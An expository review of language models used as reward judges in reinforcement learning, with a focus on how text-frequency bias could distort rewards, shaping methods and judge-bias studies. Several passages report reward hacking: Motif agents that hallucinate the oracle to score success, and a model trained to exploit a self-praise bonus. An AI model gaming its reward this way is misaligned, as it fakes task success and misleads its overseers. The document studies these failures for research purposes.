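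In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect. Starting from state $s$ and following policy $\pi$, that total is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots]$$

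where $R_1$ is the first reward, $R_2$ the second, and so on. The discount $\gamma$ is at most 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less.

It is much harder to define a reward for keeping a kitchen in good order than for a game with a score. Developers therefore sometimes use a language model as a *reward judge* to assess an agent's behaviour, and they can turn its output into a reward in several ways.

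### The probability of a description

A misjudged frequency can directly distort the reward when the reward is the log probability that the judge assigns to a description of what happened. *Extracting Zero-shot Common Sense from Large Language Models* (2022), a paper on how robots can recognise rooms, uses such scores as a stand-in for how likely a fact is to be true. For example, "Bathrooms often contain toilets" should score higher than "Bathrooms often contain stoves."

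Since word scores partly follow text frequency, a reward of this kind would bring the skew of text into training. The reward also would not depend on the stakes. A probable description would get a higher reward than an improbable one, even if the improbable one describes the robot preventing a flood.

The logarithm makes low probabilities especially influential. In an example from *Beyond Prediction* (2026), the reward is the log probability a model gives to the correct action, minus the log probability of a random guess among four actions. A probability of 0.999 gives a reward of about 1.4, while 0.001 gives a penalty of about 5.5 (the paper prints 5.62), so one low estimate cancels four nearly perfect ones. Two of Shwartz and Choi's models gave blinking a score of zero, which would make the penalty infinite.

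*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) uses an action's log probability, which it calls the model's "instinct", as one of several rewards in a search for good plans. *TOPReward* (2026) gives a judge model a video of a robot and a statement that the robot completes a certain task, then bases the reward on the probability of the answer "True". The researchers also tried the probability of the whole instruction, but it worked less well. A frequency estimate should matter mainly when the video is unclear, because a model that can see an open drawer doesn't have to rely on how often drawers are open.

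### A yes-or-no verdict

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, instead asked GPT-3 whether the agent had satisfied the user's aim. Along with this question, the prompt contained a description of the task, the user's aim, and a written record of what the agent did. A short program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

A judge can reach many such verdicts without estimating a frequency. In one task, an agent negotiated over books, hats and balls, and some users wanted it to be stubborn, which meant repeating the same proposal. The judge could check for this in the record of the negotiation. On average, it labelled 90% of the negotiations correctly, and 91% of the decisions in a game about dividing money.

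Text frequency may still have affected a third task. Kwon and colleagues listed the possible outcomes of well-known games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked GPT-3 which ones met a definition of, for example, fairness. When they shuffled the payoffs so that familiar moves no longer had their usual results, accuracy fell for most of the definitions, although the prompt still contained all the information GPT-3 needed. They suspect that its training data included these games with their usual payoffs. If so, the payoffs common in that data partly overrode the ones given in the prompt.

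Developers now train chatbots with a more detailed version of this method, in which a judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Some criteria are easy to check, such as whether the answer has three paragraphs, but others depend on how common something is. For example, a judge deciding whether advice about a headache is sensible has to take into account that very few headaches come from brain tumours.

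### Goals that the model suggests

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used a language model to suggest what an agent should try. They tested their method, ELLM, in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The language model received a list of verbs and a description of the agent's surroundings, and generated goals. A smaller model then compared each goal with a description of what the agent had just done. If the two were similar enough, the agent received a reward, but only once per goal in each episode.

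In this method, the model's frequency estimates can affect which goals it suggests, and leaving a goal out has a different effect from giving it a low score. The model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent had no reward for learning to make one. Du and colleagues warn that such omissions can permanently prevent an agent from learning a skill. Reporting bias could cause them, since writers skip ordinary intermediate steps. But it is a doubtful explanation for the pickaxe, because any guide to Minecraft has good reason to mention one, and the researchers say such errors often come from a lack of domain knowledge.

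About 65% of the suggested goals were sensible and achievable. Goals that went against common sense made up 16.4% of the suggestions but 32.4% of the goals that earned a reward, so they influenced training more than their share of the suggestions would indicate. Even so, the agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty.

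A second experiment depended more directly on knowing what is usual. The agent had to tidy a simulated house, and the judge answered yes or no when asked whether each object belonged in each place. The answer key came from people's views of where things normally go. Across four rooms, the judge rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. Agents did much better in the two rooms where the judge recognised more right places. Some of the judge's mistakes were debatable, such as its answer about a vase on the living-room table.

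### Comparisons turned into a reward model

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had Llama 2 compare pairs of short messages from NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon. For each pair, it answered that the first message was better, that the second was, or that neither was. The researchers then trained a separate network, called a reward model, to give each message a number $r$ that fitted these choices:

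$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If the judge prefers message $a$ nine times out of ten, the reward model's scores for the two messages should differ by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The agent trains on the reward model without querying Llama 2 again, so any consistent skew in the comparisons becomes part of the reward.

A model asked only which event is better may still rely on its estimate of what usually follows each one. "The door opens" was among the highest-rated messages, presumably because open doors tend to lead somewhere. A model that overestimated how often doors hide monsters might rate the message lower. Motif divides the reward by a power of the number of times a message has already appeared in the episode. That count comes from the agent's own experience rather than from text, and dividing by it limits how much reward the agent can get from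 any one overrated event.

Agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself. In a harder task, finding a character called the oracle, agents trained on both Motif's reward and the game's reward learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations. They then hallucinated the oracle, and the game counted this as success. When the researchers reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the agents looked for the real oracle instead. Neither behaviour came from a frequency error, but the contrast shows how much a small change in a judge's preferences can alter what an agent learns.

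### A puddle in the kitchen

To see when a misjudged frequency changes the reward, suppose a household agent finds a large puddle. Either someone spilled something or a pipe burst. A puddle this large is ten times as likely after a burst pipe as after a spill, but spills are 200 times as common. The odds of a burst pipe are therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{burst} \mid \text{puddle})}{P(\text{spill} \mid \text{puddle})} = 10 \times \frac{1}{200} = \frac{1}{20}$$

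which makes the chance of a burst pipe 1 in 21, or 4.8%. People write about burst pipes far more readily than about spilled water, so a judge that relied on text might treat the two as equally common. Its odds would be 10 to 1, and it would put the chance at 91%.

Shutting off the water does 1 unit of harm, through inconvenience. If ignoring a burst does $C$ units of harm, a judge that weighs these harms should reward shutting off the water when the chance of a burst is greater than $1/C$.

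| Cost of an ignored burst | Chance needed to justify shutting off the water | Accurate judge (4.8%) | Skewed judge (91%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 95% | leave it on | leave it on |
| 15 | 6.7% | leave it on | shut it off |
| 100 | 1% | shut it off | shut it off |

The two judges disagree only if ignoring a burst pipe is between 1.1 and 21 times as bad as shutting off the water. Outside that range, the skewed judge still rewards the right action, even though it is badly wrong about burst pipes. So a skewed frequency changes which action the agent learns only if it moves an estimate across a decision threshold. Near the threshold, a much smaller error is enough. At a ratio of 15, for example, a judge that estimated spills to be 130 times as common as burst pipes, instead of 200, would reward the wrong action.

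A high reward for guarding against a rare event therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge has misjudged how often the event happens. If ignoring a burst carries a penalty of 100, the accurate judge also rewards shutting off the water, even though there is no burst 20 times out of 21. Overestimating the danger also does less harm than underestimating it in this example, because a needless shut-off carries a penalty of 1, while leaving the water on carries an average penalty of 4.8 per puddle.

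Strong evidence can make the skew harmless too. Suppose the agent sees water spraying from a joint, and this is 10,000 times as likely with a burst pipe as with a spill. The accurate judge then puts the chance of a burst at 98%, and the skewed judge puts it at almost 100%.

Some systems, such as the one in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), convert the probability that an agent has reached its goal into a reward of 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 50%, estimates of 60% and 95% give the same reward. A reward that varies continuously with the estimate passes on more of the error. If a burst costs 100, shutting off the water saves 3.8 on average, but the skewed judge's estimate implies a saving of 90, so an agent could leave a more valuable job whenever it sees a puddle.

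### Why training finds the bias

A judge can be wrong in two ways, and training treats them very differently. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. They define reward hacking as training that raises the average of $B$ while the true reward stays level or falls.

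In the puddle example, with the loss from a burst set at 15, shutting off the water has a true average reward of −0.3. The skewed judge gives it an average of 12.6, which is a bias of 12.9. Suppose the judge's scores also vary at random by about 13 either way. After one puddle, this noise could easily hide the bias. After 100 puddles, the noise averages out to about 1.3 either way, while the bias is still 12.9. The bias pushes the policy towards shutting off the water after every puddle, whereas the noise mostly cancels because it pushes towards shutting off the water after some puddles and away from it after others.

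A bias affects the policy only if it differs between the available actions. A judge that added 12.9 to every score would not change the choice between mopping and shutting off the water.

Noise can also turn into bias if a judge's mistakes repeat. In the game about dividing money, Kwon and colleagues cut costs by asking GPT-3 about each of 50 proposals only once and reusing the saved answers as rewards throughout training. If an answer was wrong by chance, the agent received the wrong reward every time that proposal came up.

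True quality is usually impossible to observe, so Wang, Hao and their co-authors deliberately added biases to the reward. They trained a small language model on a judge's scores, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a particular feature, such as self-praise in the answer. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. On a benchmark of medical questions, ordinary training raised the model's result from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

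The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature already correlated with good answers, because training then encouraged both at once. In the other two experiments it never began, and the researchers suspect that the model produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to affect training.

None of the four features tested concerns how common anything is. If a frequency skew works the same way, though, the household agent should find it quickly, because it encounters puddles in its normal work and shutting a valve is a simple action to try.

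### A bonus or a potential

Developers can also combine the judge's score with a true reward. The household agent's true reward might depend on actual water damage and inconvenience, with the judge's score added as guidance because real damage is too rare to learn from quickly. Adding guidance like this is called reward shaping, and how developers add the score determines whether a skewed score can change the best policy.

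Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a bicycle. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. To help it learn, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With no discount and no time limit, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes researchers who had the same problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

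The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and rewards the agent for the change in potential when it moves to a new state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move forward, it falls by 3 with each move back. Going forward and back adds nothing and takes two moves.

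Over a whole episode, each potential that the agent gains on entering a state disappears again when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of zero, all that remains is minus the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. *HarnessMDP* (2026) writes this result, for episodes of fixed length without a discount, as

$$J_{\Phi}(\pi) = J(\pi) - C$$

where $J$ is the expected true reward, $J_\Phi$ is the expected reward with the potential added, and $C$ is the average potential of the starting states. Subtracting the same constant from every policy can't change which one is best, however inaccurate the potentials are.

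In the earlier puddle example, suppose ignoring a burst pipe carries a penalty of 15. The skewed judge scores the kitchen at 2 with a puddle, 1 after mopping, and 5 with the water shut off, because it treats shutting off the water as averting a disaster. The episode then ends.

| | Mop the floor | Shut off the water |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | −0.71 | −1 |
| Judge's score of the result, added as a bonus | +1 | +5 |
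| Total with the bonus | 0.29 | 4 |
| Judge's scores used as a potential | (1 − 2) + (0 − 1) = −2 | (5 − 2) + (0 − 5) = −2 |
| Total with the potential | −2.71 | −3 |

Mopping is actually the better choice, but the bonus ranks shutting off the water above it. The potential keeps the correct order, provided it is set to zero when the episode ends. If the episode stopped with the water off and the potential still at 5, the agent would keep a gain of 3, and shutting off the water would again score higher than mopping.

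An inaccurate potential can still slow learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. A skewed potential is therefore like a bad first guess, which experience can correct.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested this with simulated robot arms. They had a small multimodal model compare pairs of pictures, as Llama 2 had compared messages for Motif, and used the resulting reward model as a potential. An earlier method, which adds the reward model's output directly to the true reward, helped in two of the five tasks in their main comparison but interfered with learning in the other three. In a further test on opening a door,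 they replaced the multimodal model with a program whose comparisons were always wrong. The agents started slowly but still learned the task.

Current practice often lacks this protection. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write code for extra rewards, such as a bonus for picking up a key, without requiring it to use potentials. In a simple game about avoiding lava, the agents' average success rate was 64% without the extra reward and 38% with it, though results varied widely between runs. The researchers note that bonuses paid at every step can also make it worthwhile to delay finishing. Unprotected bonuses can also be very useful. In another game, success rose to 98% after the model revised its code in response to diagnosed failures, compared with 2% without extra rewards.

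The guarantee covers only scores for states, so a judge that scores actions or whole episodes doesn't fit the formula directly. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) cites a demonstration that one method for converting arbitrary bonuses into potentials can change which policy is best. Even when the guarantee holds, the agent may not find the best policy before training ends.

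A potential has to be added to a true reward. When a judge scores a chatbot's answers against a rubric, its score is often the only reward, so using that score only as a potential would leave the chatbot nothing to learn from. When the score is used as the reward instead, training depends directly on the judge's accuracy, including its estimates of how common things are.

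## Do language-model judges favour the rare and dramatic?

No one seems to have tested directly whether language-model judges favour the rare and dramatic. A direct test would show a judge pairs of equally good answers or courses of action, one suited to an ordinary event and the other to a dramatic event, and check whether it consistently chose the one suited to the dramatic event. Researchers have instead measured other preferences, both in judges and in models that select or summarise text. Some results suggest a preference for the familiar and others a preference for the striking. Both can be true because the studies measured different things.

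### Predictable, typical or striking

A judge can prefer a description because its wording is predictable, because the event is typical, or because the content is striking. These qualities don't always go together:

| Description | Wording | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The robot mopped up the spilled milk." | predictable | common | dull |
| "The robot blotted the milk with Tuesday's crossword." | surprising | common | dull |
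| "The robot saved the family from the fire." | predictable | rare | striking |
| "The robot found eleven corks under the fridge." | surprising | rare | dull |

Reporting bias makes these preferences harder to separate. A judge that learned from text how often things happen might overestimate how common house fires are. It could then favour the third description because it prefers typical events. A judge with an accurate estimate of how rare fires are would make the same choice if it preferred dramatic events.

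### Choosing posts for a feed

The closest thing to a direct test is Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues' *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), in which GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked ten posts from each set of 100 taken from X (formerly Twitter). When the models were asked only to rank the posts, the share about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest. The models also tended to choose longer and more negative posts.

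This apparent preference for striking content may partly reflect differences in the posts' quality. A post about a new law may interest many people, while half of a conversation between two friends makes little sense to a stranger. The models seldom chose posts that mention another user, which suggests they were partly avoiding such fragments. The preference also depended on what the models were asked to find. A post's topic explained 11.4% of the variation in their choices when they looked for controversial posts, but only 1.0% when they looked for posts likely to become popular.

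A model can also choose a post about a murder without estimating how common murder is, so the experiment can't show whether the models misjudged frequencies.

### Text that a judge finds easy to predict

The best evidence that judges favour the familiar concerns wording. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) suspected that judges favour their own answers. To test this, they used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other chatbot's. The researchers used the difference, 0.52, as their measure of self-preference.

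That figure may exaggerate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so even a perfect judge would show a large gap if people sometimes chose the worse answer. For example, if GPT-4's answer was really better in 95% of pairs and people chose wrongly 8% of the time, a perfect judge would show a gap of 0.62.

Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour their own answers because those answers are easy for them to predict. They couldn't test this on GPT-4, whose word probabilities weren't available, so they used six open models. Most of the six favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 also favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. The explanation is plausible for GPT-4 too.

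Preference training is a possible source of this habit, since human raters also tend to favour predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this by following two families of models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through instruction tuning and preference training. At each stage, the model wrote very short stories and also judged pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured a story's predictability by its average surprise per token:

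$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the story's $i$-th token, $n$ is the number of tokens, and the probabilities come from a separate reader model. A lower score means a more predictable story. The formula includes the writing prompt because, without it, the reader model gives low probability to the first few words of any story. A story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 without the prompt, while the base models' stories averaged about 2 with the prompt.

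Training made the writing more predictable. Measured with the other family's base model, surprisal per token was 7.0% to 9.2% lower in the trained OLMo-2 models' stories than in their own base model's, and 24% to 25% lower in the trained Zephyr models' stories.

The judges changed much less. The researchers asked them which of two stories was better, and estimated how their choices depended on the difference in surprise, allowing for length. Being one unit more predictable raised a story's chance of being chosen by 5.7 percentage points for the OLMo-2 base model, and by 6.9 points after all stages of training. The average pair differed by only 0.4 units, so the more predictable story's advantage rose from about 2.3 points to 2.8. Zephyr instead shifted towards less predictable stories. These estimates are rough because there were only ten writing prompts, but the researchers calculate that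 training probably added at most about 5 points to the preference for predictable stories, even in pairs that differed widely.

This result is compatible with that of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished judges with people. A judge could acquire the habit in pretraining and keep it, and the OLMo-2 base model already had a slight preference for predictable stories. In the story experiment, though, the two stories in each pair came from different training stages, so the more predictable one usually also came from the more fully trained model. The researchers therefore don't claim to know which way the judges lean.

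The wording of the question affected the judges' choices much more than training did. Every judge reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order when asked which text was *better*. But when asked which was *more creative*, the instruction-tuned Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. A developer who used Zephyr to reward creativity would be rewarding improbable text, but not because Zephyr had misjudged how often events happen.

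Reward models may also favour common words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also asked about the "best" and "worst" thing. Eight models gave higher scores to more common words for "greatest", ten did for "best" and seven did for "worst". After the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, five models did so for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst".

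In one comparison, people ranked breathing about 16th among more than 7,000 things, while reward models ranked it 321st on average. This gap may not mean that the models undervalue ordinary things, because 321st is still in the top 5%, and something near the top of one list is likely to be lower on another. People and models were also judging how great breathing is, not how common it is.

None of these experiments measures a preference for typical events. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) comes closest, citing a finding by Park and colleagues that judges prefer answers containing commonly encountered knowledge. Because of reporting bias, such a judge might have encountered plane crashes more often than safe landings in its training text.

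Dramatic stories can also have predictable wording, as the detective stories described earlier did. In a follow-up to the story experiment, the researchers asked Zephyr for stories that it would give a probability of under 10%. It wrote about apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms, but these stories were no harder for a separate model to predict than Zephyr's ordinary ones.

### What models keep when they retell a story

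Evidence of a liking for the striking comes mainly from retelling. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT shorten a story, then shorten its own version, for three rounds. They took their material from earlier experiments in which people had retold stories, and ran each chain five times. ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had:

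| Content that ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Difference in share kept, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | other negative or neutral statements | 52 |
| Social information, such as an affair | non-social information, such as the weather | 32 |
| Negative events | positive events | 12 |
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | details that don't | 6 |

Most of the loss came in the first round, so a single summary is enough to produce the effect.

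The result for threats is the largest, but it may reflect good judgment. The text was a report on a product that a friend wanted to buy, such as running shoes. One statement was that the strap could cause sprained ankles, and another was that the fabric might smell. A useful summary would keep the warning about ankles even if such injuries were very rare. As with the burst pipe in the earlier example, giving weight to a rare harm doesn't show that anyone has overestimated its frequency.

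A more relevant detail comes from the story about negative and positive events, in which the main character sees a man take an old woman's bag. He could be stealing it or helping her carry it. ChatGPT mostly interpreted ambiguous details like this one negatively. Because it had to infer what was happening, its assumptions about what usually happens could have affected its answer. But the phrase "take someone's bag" may itself suggest theft, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield did not compare the answers with how often men actually steal or help.

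No one seems to have repeated these experiments on newer models with the same stories. The most similar recent work is *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), in which Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on the important parts of a text 100 times in a row. In one test, every text announced the same change of job, but in a different emotional tone. Anxiety was still the main emotion at the end of 96% of the chains that began with it, compared with 94% for anger, 89% for joy and only 4% for disgust. Intense emotion faded, and the most excited text fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. When the model then rewrote the anxious texts for a human reader, only 27% were still mainly anxious.

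These results concern tone, since the event was the same in every post. A model could keep a warning about sprained ankles and state it calmly, so the two studies don't conflict. Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's tests is closer to the earlier experiments because different kinds of content competed for space. The text gave four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The model kept as much of the argument about violence on campus as when it passed that argument on alone, but less than half as much of the one about the university's reputation. It kept more of the argument for free speech when the other arguments were present than when they weren't, so persuasiveness may have helped rather than threat.

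Retelling also differs from judging. A model might mention a burst pipe in a summary because readers would want to know about it, but still reward a robot for mopping up an ordinary puddle.

Research on the judges themselves offers only hints that they favour the striking. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a "novelty bias" in Qwen3-8B, which favours unconventional ideas over practical ones when acting as a judge. *JudgeProfile* (2026) finds that judges prefer vividness and novelty, but they prefer depth and politeness about as strongly. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), judges of recorded speech preferred the richer of two clips with the same meaning 71% of the time, compared with 55% for human listeners. Since the meaning was the same, this preference concerns expression rather than events, and it largely disappeared when the judges scored each clip separately.

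### Measuring a judge with matched pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested one preference at a time using pairs of answers that differ mainly in a single feature. For jargon, they had a language model rewrite an answer with more technical terms, then rewrite the result to remove them. They compared the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would be in both. They did the same for length, structure (such as lists), vagueness and flattery, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged every pair.

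They calculated *skew*, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration*, the share in which the judge disagrees with the majority of people. A judge choosing at random would score about 50% on both.

The researchers tested four reward models and three chat models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). On average, the models' choices differed from people's on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. The chat models' choices differed most on length and vagueness.

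The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too, so the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs. Without the comparison with people, the 89.5% figure would suggest a severe bias.

Part of the problem seems to come from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn a slight preference like this into a much stronger one. Further training on pairs in which the plainer version is marked as better reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%.

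A reward model could exaggerate a slight preference for dramatic answers in the same way, but none of the five features concerns events. Applying the method to reporting bias would also require comparison with measured frequencies rather than people's own estimates, which can be skewed too.

### An experiment that would isolate reporting bias

In the earlier puddle example, the puddle was 20 times as likely to come from a spill as from a burst pipe, and needlessly shutting off the water did 1 unit of harm. If ignoring a burst pipe does 21 units of harm, mopping and shutting off the water cause the same harm on average, so an accurate judge should have no consistent preference between them. The skewed judge in that example, which put the chance of a burst at 91%, would strongly prefer shutting off the water.

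Researchers could then vary the harm stated in the prompt and find the value $C^*$ at which the judge switches from one action to the other. The probability implied by its choices is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{C^*}$$

A judge that switches at 21 treats the chance of a burst as 4.8%, the correct figure, while one that switches at 1.1 treats it as 91%.

An estimate could be too high because of caution or a bias towards dramatic answers, rather than a mistake about frequency. To tell these apart, researchers could repeat the test with the true frequency in the prompt. If the preference for shutting off the water disappeared, the judge had probably overestimated how common burst pipes are. If it remained, the judge either favoured the dramatic option or was not using the number. GPT-3 sometimes seemed not to use the payoffs in Kwon and colleagues' games, so the researchers should also vary the stated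 frequency and check whether the judge's preference changes.

Researchers would need many kinds of event, including some that are rare but widely reported, such as plane crashes, and others that are equally rare but seldom mentioned. Reporting bias should make a judge overestimate the probability of the first kind much more than the second. If it overestimated both equally, it would more likely have a general difficulty with small probabilities. OLMo-2 would be a good model to start with because its developers have published its training text, so researchers could count how often that text mentions each event.

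The descriptions should also match in length and predictability. A story from *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a study of how people retell stories, could serve as a template. It describes a disease outbreak in a hospital, and its two versions are identical except that the likely source in one is contaminated faeces. Short, plain descriptions would be safest. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tried to make stories less predictable by making word choice more random, but some stopped making sense, and a judge would have had good reason to reject those.

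Each pair should appear in both orders, and the judge should also score each action on its own, since the speech judges' preference depended on the method. With 100 independent pairs, chance alone could move the result by about 10 percentage points either way, and with 400 by about 5. Rewording one example about a puddle 400 times would not produce 400 independent pairs, because the judge might be wrong about puddles in particular.

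Finally, researchers should train an agent on the judge's scores, because fixed pairs can miss problems that appear only in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for length when training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Similarly, a household agent whose judge no longer overestimated the chance of a burst pipe might stop shutting off the water but start calling a plumber about every puddle.
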